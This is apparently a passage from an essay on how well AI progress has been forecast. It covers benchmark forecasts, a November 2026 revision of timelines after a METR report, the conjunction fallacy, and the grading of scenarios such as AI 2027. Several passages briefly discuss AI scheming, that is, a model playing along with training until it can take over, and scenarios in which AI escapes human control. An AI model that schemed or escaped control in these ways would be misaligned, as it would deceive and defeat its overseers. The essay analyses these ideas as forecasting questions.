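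Forecasts made for the end of 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, forecasters expected a score of 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60%, and the corrected result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in this exercise also underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

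In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The starting point had been 1.5 hours, so more than four fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had happened by early May.

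Longer-range forecasts about mathematics have been less accurate. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 expectations had risen. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026.

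In most of these errors about AI capabilities, progress came sooner than forecasters expected. The exceptions include the people who expected the fastest progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was slower than in their own scenario.

The errors also seem larger at longer horizons. Forecasts made about a year ahead were often close, those made about three years ahead were poor, and the 2023 forecast for a great mathematical problem was 24 years too late. But these forecasts came from different people answering different questions. The worst errors may also share a cause, because language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected. One such surprise could spoil every three-year forecast from 2022, so the bad forecasts from that year are not independent pieces of evidence about how people think.

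### The revision of November 2026

Forecasters who study AI timelines full-time, with detailed models, can also be surprised at short range. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier, but that they were "somewhat more confident" because of better models and evidence.

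Less than three months later, they revised their views sharply. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast had allowed for faster progress than the others, but even his model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

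In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with access to such AI would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, everyone who wrote the update thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

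These dates came from extending several trends, including the recent pace of progress and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, rather than from a vague impression. Most of these methods gave dates in the second half of 2027, though extending the speed-up that workers reported gave mid-2028. Among runs of the forecasters' existing model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. But several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

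METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the low end, if 80% of the speed-up were due to AI, AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by only about 1.2. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

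In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace of development. The second criticism is serious because a rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she expects next month's report to raise her estimate, she should raise it now.

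Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a different objection, that METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research but not whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to an AI that beats top experts at everything else. Many people with longer timelines doubt that step. An AI that broadly capable might need data from fields outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. If he is right, the forecasters have overlooked a slow step, as in the invented six-year forecast.

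Others object that the trends measure something simpler than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmark trends with figures on actual AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the trends implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmarks leave out many of the complications of a workplace, so a forecaster who treats the two as equivalent is oversimplifying. This is the kind of mistake Hanson describes, but Naam's comparison is about AI that companies are using now, so the mistake doesn't require a distant event.

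The revision is therefore poor evidence of abstraction bias. Construal-level theory would predict more caution as an event approaches and its details become visible. Here, experts with a detailed model gave an event less than a 4% chance, thought within three months that it had happened, and then made a bold forecast about the following year. They may have relied too much on their model in August, or on one report in November, but neither error would come from thinking about something far away.

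Modest changes in evidence can also lead to large changes in forecast dates. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete must double eight times before it can replace researchers. If each doubling takes six months, that will take four years. If new evidence suggests each doubling takes four months, it will take two years and eight months. When progress compounds like this, forecasts will be unstable even if forecasters reason well.

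### What would count as abstraction bias

Ordinary uncertainty would also make errors grow with the horizon. If each year brings an independent surprise of about the same size, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of years, so a nine-year forecast will miss by three times as much as a one-year forecast. A good forecaster allows for this by tripling her margin. We should therefore compare

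actual error ÷ stated margin.

If this ratio stays about the same at every horizon, the forecaster understands how much she doesn't know, however simple her picture is. If it grows, she is overconfident about the distant future. Suppose her margin contains the result 68% of the time in one-year forecasts. If the errors follow a bell curve and she uses the same margin for nine-year forecasts, it will contain the result only about 26% of the time.

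The surveys do not show that AI researchers make this mistake in general. In the raw answers that Adamczewski reports, the median respondent who named dates put the chance that machines will be able to do every task at 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which is a very wide range. But medians can hide individuals who are much too sure. When Adamczewski combined the questions on tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Some of this disagreement comes from the wording of the questions, but many of these people will probably prove badly overconfident in one direction or the other. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that disagreement between experts accounted for about as much of the variation in their forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty did.

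Even if overconfidence grew with the forecast horizon, abstraction might not be the cause. People may be careless about distant forecasts because nobody will score them soon, as Armor and Sackett's experiments might suggest. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could promise some forecasters a public score and ask others to list specific obstacles and shortcuts before giving a date. Abstraction would be the better explanation if the lists brought stated margins of error closer to actual errors, and did so more for distant forecasts than for near ones. Carelessness would be the better explanation if only the promise of a score helped.

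Participants in the 2022 tournament made their three-year and eight-year forecasts at the same time. When the eight-year questions resolve in 2030, researchers can then check, without a new experiment, whether the same people were more overconfident about the later date. One of these questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Researchers will need to look at green technology as well as AI, so that the result doesn't depend on one unexpected run of progress.

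## Whether concrete scenarios correct the bias or add another

If people picture distant AI futures too simply, writing a detailed scenario can help, because the writer has to decide who builds the system, what it costs, who objects and what happens the month after. But detail is also persuasive, so people who write or read a scenario may overestimate the probability of that particular future, even if their picture of the future has improved.

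The forecaster who left out the regulators when she thought about AI reading hospital scans said 80% when she should have said 45%. If she writes a scenario, she can hardly avoid the regulators, and she may have them permit the practice. Her picture is then more complete, but if she bases her forecast on the story, she will still say 80%, because she has only guessed that the regulators would permit it.

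### What writing the steps exposes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from clumsy AI assistants to superhuman AI within about three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded it all and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending. They argue that writing a complete scenario makes a writer notice questions she hadn't considered, and can make a possibility seem more or less likely.

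Daniel Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. When the story reached the point where millions of people were talking to chatbots, he saw that they would ask the chatbots whether they had feelings, and that companies would have to decide how the chatbots should reply. He told Clara Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the question had occurred to him only because the story had reached that point. Few people were asking about this in 2021.

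The strongest example comes from the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which recommends testing any policy by writing a plausible story in which it works. In their next scenario, the project's staff wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before AI could replace the best programmers. The agreement had sounded like a single step, but when they wrote it out, they saw that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, starting years earlier in the scenario, and changed their real policy priorities too.

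The same method can expose a bad analogy, such as the one between AI that can do all office work and earlier automation, to which governments have often responded by retraining workers. A scenario writer who proposes retraining has to say what the workers retrain for, how many such jobs there are, and how soon AI will do those as well.

Staff at the project also check whether each scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. This guards well against the united "them" that worried Hanson, because a writer who asks what each company and government wants will find it harder to treat them as a bloc. But one reader objected that national leaders often act from pride or on a whim. If so, a writer who gives everybody a sensible strategy will make the future look more purposeful than it will be.

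Staff at the AI Futures Project think most AI policy proposals fail this kind of test, but this is their judgement, not the result of a count. They also accept that passing, though necessary, isn't enough to justify adopting a proposal.

In *Near-mode thinking on AI* (2024), Olli Järviniemi writes that a year earlier he had been confident that advanced AI would scheme by default, meaning that it would play along with its training until it could take over. He then began working on tests of whether the upcoming GPT-5 could do this, and had to list what a language model would need. It would have to know that its inputs were prompts written by people, know that it was in training and what the training rewarded, reason in this way whatever the input, and never reveal what it was doing. He concluded that he had been overconfident.

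Concrete thinking also raised some of his estimates. He had thought a 25% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was too high. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system missed gold by one point. He concluded that he had been asking whether AI had "Real Intelligence", when he should have imagined DeepMind trying to win and asked which methods it would use.

So detail does not always make an outcome seem more likely. However, Järviniemi is one person, and he learned a lot about real models while his thinking became more concrete, so we can't tell whether the knowledge or the concreteness changed his mind. He also began to take automated safety research seriously after sketching a procedure for it, although he expected the sketch to fail "for dozens of reasons". He may have noticed a real possibility, or found the idea more plausible because he could now picture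 it.

### Likely steps and unlikely stories

Yudkowsky makes the case against detail in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. A story is true only if all its parts are true, so each new detail can only lower its probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People who judge the detailed story more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each of which is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. Then the chance of the whole story is

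0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

With ten such steps, the probability of the whole story is about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable may still think the story will probably happen.

Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake because they average the plausibility of a story's parts. He suggests measuring implausibility in bits, where each bit halves the probability, and adding up the bits. In his example, one claim about President Reagan has 1 bit of implausibility (a probability of 1/2) and another has 4 bits (1/16), so the two together have 5 bits (1/32). Someone who averaged them would get 2.5 bits, or about 18%, and would think the pair nearly three times as likely as the less likely claim alone. He recommends stopping at each detail to ask how anyone knows it. If a futurist says that China will break a treaty on nanotechnology, that means asking why it has to be China.

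Kokotajlo accepts the arithmetic. He told Collier that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that anyone who writes one will get many things wrong. But a scenario is one sample from many possible futures, and what usually matters is how many of them end in the same way. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes to an outcome, and each has a 5% chance, then the chance of the outcome is

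10 × 0.05 = 0.50.

The outcome has a 50% chance of happening even though each of the ten stories is 95% likely to be false. Showing that a particular AI takeover story is improbable therefore does little to show that a takeover is improbable.

This reply is correct, but it requires the writer to have identified the other nine routes and estimated their probabilities well. If the routes are independent rather than mutually exclusive, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Small errors also add up. A writer who gives each of the ten exclusive routes 8% instead of 5% will reach a total of 80% instead of 50%, and it is hard to tell 8% from 5% by looking at one story.

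Multiplying steps can also mislead people in the opposite direction. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at about 2%, roughly the chance of winning six coin flips in a row. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that a probability was wrong, but Yudkowsky has used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many steps, give each a middling chance, and forget that a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than they thought. If the five steps above are each 90% likely rather than 80%, the story's chance rises from 33% to 59%.

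A writer who builds a scenario by asking what will most likely happen next can also leave out too many surprises. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of bringing a major surprise, such as a war or a financial crash. The likeliest next year never contains one, so the writer will produce five years without any. But the chance of five such years is only 33%, and on average there would be one surprise. The scenario could be full of prices, dates and product names and still be smoother than the real future, which was Hanson's complaint about abstract pictures.

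### How detail changes what people believe

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known experiments on this question. One involved 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. Half estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

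At least one group must have been wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. The story about Poland may have led its readers to overestimate the probability. Or the other analysts may have underestimated it because they couldn't think of a reason for a suspension, in which case the detail helped by supplying one. A scenario writer who moves from 0.14% to 0.47% might be correcting a failure of imagination, but she should then also raise her estimate for a suspension of any kind to at least 0.47%.

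This defence applies less well to other experiments. Yudkowsky describes one in which people bet on a sequence appearing somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One of the three options was RGRRR, and another was GRGRRR, the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% chose it, presumably because its larger share of greens made it seem more typical of the die.

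Researchers have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times, so the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of distance on abstraction, but they disagree about what it means. In the standard example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Collins recounts the long dispute that followed in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-workers argued that people may take "probable" in an everyday sense, and that the error is less common when people are asked how many of 100 such women are bank tellers. Later experiments found that people often still make the error with this wording, and that many make it even when they bet money. Small groups who discuss the question make it less often than individuals, particularly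 if they are paid for correct answers.

Listing the ways an event could happen has a different effect from adding details with "and". Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People judge an event more probable when the description lists its components, and less probable when the description lists the components of the alternative. For example, students estimated on average that 58% of American deaths had natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%.

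The true figure was above 90%, so listing the components improved that estimate. But the same procedure raised the estimate for unnatural causes, which was already too high, from 32% to 53%. The effect also depends on what is on the list. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from disease less likely when the description gave atypical examples, such as cirrhosis. A report that lists ten ways AI could cause a catastrophe will probably raise readers' estimates if the ten are vivid, and might lower them if they are obscure. We can't tell from either change whether the original estimate was too low.

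Merely imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and each group became more likely to expect the result it had imagined. But in a later study by Steven Sherman and colleagues, people who imagined catching an invented disease thought they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

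The second result may matter more for AI. If people find a future hard to imagine, they may treat the difficulty as evidence against it, and a good scenario would correct this. But if a scenario makes an unlikely future easy to imagine, readers will make the opposite mistake. The experiments were fairly small and predate modern safeguards such as preregistration, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

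In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts on Canada and Japan to work through detailed scenarios for those countries' futures and give probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes. Afterward, the probabilities often added up to more than one, so at least some were too high. Experts who drew on many considerations, whom Hanson and Tetlock both regard as better forecasters, were affected more than those who relied on one big idea. They could see how almost any outcome might happen, and raised its probability each time. If a set of exclusive forecasts adds up to 1.5, dividing each by 1.5 makes them consistent, but doesn't correct the errors of a forecaster who inflated some more than others.

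Some evidence favours scenarios. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues later randomly assigned forecasters in a tournament to different kinds of training. One course taught them to generate possible futures and warned them against assigning probabilities that add up to more than one. Those who took it forecast better than people with no training, although a course on probability helped at least as much. In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported experiments in which practitioners judged long-term investments before and after using several scenarios. Scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall, but more of them chose flexible investments afterwards. That shift could help people who must act before they know which future is coming, even if their forecasts are no better.

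### How two AI scenarios have fared

*What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027* contain enough claims tied to specific dates for people to grade them. Jonny Spicer graded the first for the years 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo also reviewed his own essay in the interview with Collier.

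Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) had earlier checked the first few months. An AI consultant with no connection to the authors keeps a running record, reported in *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), but he partly calibrates his grades against theirs.

| Scenario | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Spicer, with comments from Lifland | Of 35 predictions, 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, 7 wrong |
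| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Its author, interviewed by Collier | Main technical steps right; propaganda, chip factories and training on games wrong |
| *AI 2027* | *Checking in on AI-2027* | About one month behind in September 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors | Measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace; most other predictions on pace |
| *AI 2027* | *AI 2027 tracker* | Of 53 predictions, 27 confirmed, ahead or on track; 9 not yet testable |

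The results are impressive for stories that nobody expected to come true in full. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo described chatbots that would write notes to themselves before answering, and then groups of AI agents that would check one another's work. His accuracy fell with time. Spicer marked seven of nine predictions fully right for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. People remember his essay because it did well, and forgotten scenarios from 2021 might have a much worse record.

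Self-grading doesn't seem to have made the grades for *AI 2027* too generous. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their results by category, which put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, although averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. But the grading depends heavily on judgement, even for numerical predictions. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of their 2025 forecasting model, and 0.66 times when measured against their published graph, which contained an error.

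Some of the misses are what we would expect if detailed scenarios can still oversimplify. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the real leaders were within about two months of each other. The authors had invented one leading company to avoid singling out a real one, so having only one leader was partly a convenience. In 2021, Kokotajlo expected developers to train AI agents by combining language models with game-playing systems. He told Collier that he had been thinking "too simplistically" and had never worked out whether this would be worth the cost.

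His other large mistake was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would help divide the internet, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the technical forecasts generally held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Each step towards a divided internet is easy to believe, so the prediction illustrates the danger Yudkowsky describes. According to the tracker for *AI 2027*, however, predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than those about capability. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tracker's main example is an AI that was unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, which is a technical ability.

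It is also unclear how much the detail in scenarios contributes to accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected fast progress would have scored well in this period, whether or not they had written a scenario. Nardo thinks the successful forecasters mostly took simple graphs seriously and extended them, which is an abstract method. To measure the effect of writing a scenario, researchers would have to record forecasters' probabilities before and after they write one and compare both sets with what happens.

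These grades also don't cover the most dramatic parts of *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own development and then either escapes human control or remains under it. Being right about products and revenue for two years does not guarantee that a scenario is right about those events.

Readers can easily mistake a scenario's date for its authors' forecast. While Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*, his median date for an explosion in AI capability moved from 2027 to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explains that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested treating the story as faster than about 80% of the futures they expected. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario saying that they didn't know when such AI would arrive. The AI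 Futures Project has since moved its dates several times, but it hasn't changed the scenario's title or the dates in the story.

### Games with several players

Someone writing a scenario alone has to invent every character's decisions, and may make the characters cooperate without noticing. In a tabletop game, different people play the governments, companies and AI systems. About 25 such games informed *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project values them because each player follows the goals of one role.

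*Intelligence Rising* is a longer-running game in which teams play AI companies and governments, and facilitators decide what follows from their choices. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported what facilitators had observed in 43 games over four years. The futures in these games were much messier than a war between humans and a united AI. Races between players repeatedly made the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

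However, the people who run the game wrote the report, and the game's rules affect its results. If the rules reward whoever develops AI first, players will race, so 43 races are weak evidence that real companies would too. The games are better for finding problems than for estimating how often they will occur.

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested role-playing against the outcomes of nine real conflicts, such as labour disputes. They disguised the conflicts and asked people to choose what had happened from a short list. People who thought carefully about each side's position were right 31% to 33% of the time, slightly more than the 28% expected from random guessing. When groups acted out the sides and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

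If this result holds for AI, a writer can't replace other players by imagining what they would want, because most of the benefit seems to come from the interaction. But the players in those experiments were people playing other people, and they worked from descriptions of real disputes. No one knows how well a person can play a superhuman AI, and a player who has seen many films about robots may again portray AI as a unified enemy.

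### Practices for scenario writers

Writers should produce several scenarios that differ in their causes and not just in how well things turn out. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* does this by combining six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It warns that the five aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each. They are suitable for checking whether a policy would survive in different conditions, but because they overlap, it would make no sense to give them probabilities that add up to 100%. A forecast needs a separate list of outcomes that can't overlap, including "something else".

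People usually assign too little probability to "something else". In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have given about 47% of the probability to "all other problems", but they gave it only 14%. Readers of a scenario likewise see one branch and have to guess how likely the rest are. A list of what the author left out, such as recessions, elections or a failed product, should help readers remember the missing branches.

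In experiments in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that asking people to explain how a different outcome could have come about also weakens the effect of explaining the first one, provided the alternative is plausible. An author who has written a fast takeover scenario should therefore try to write the most plausible scenario in which AI progress stalls.

| Practice | How well tested |
|---|---|
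| Have different people play actors with their own aims | Tested on human conflicts, with a large gain in accuracy; untested on AI |
| Explain a plausible alternative outcome | Tested in laboratory experiments; untested on AI scenarios |
| Write several contrasting scenarios | Partly tested: may encourage flexible plans, but can also inflate probabilities |
| Give separate probabilities to outcomes that can't overlap, and make them add up to 100% | The sum is a matter of logic; forecasters trained in probability did better |
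| List what the scenario leaves out | Experiments show that people neglect missing branches; the remedy itself is only reasonable |
| State which claims can be checked, and let an outsider grade them | Only reasonable |
| Record probabilities before and after writing | Only reasonable |

The last practice takes almost no effort. If a writer's probability of an AI takeover rises from 10% to 25% while she works on her scenario, she should be able to name what she learned, such as a missing safeguard or a route she had overlooked. If she can only say that the story now feels real, she should go back to 10%.
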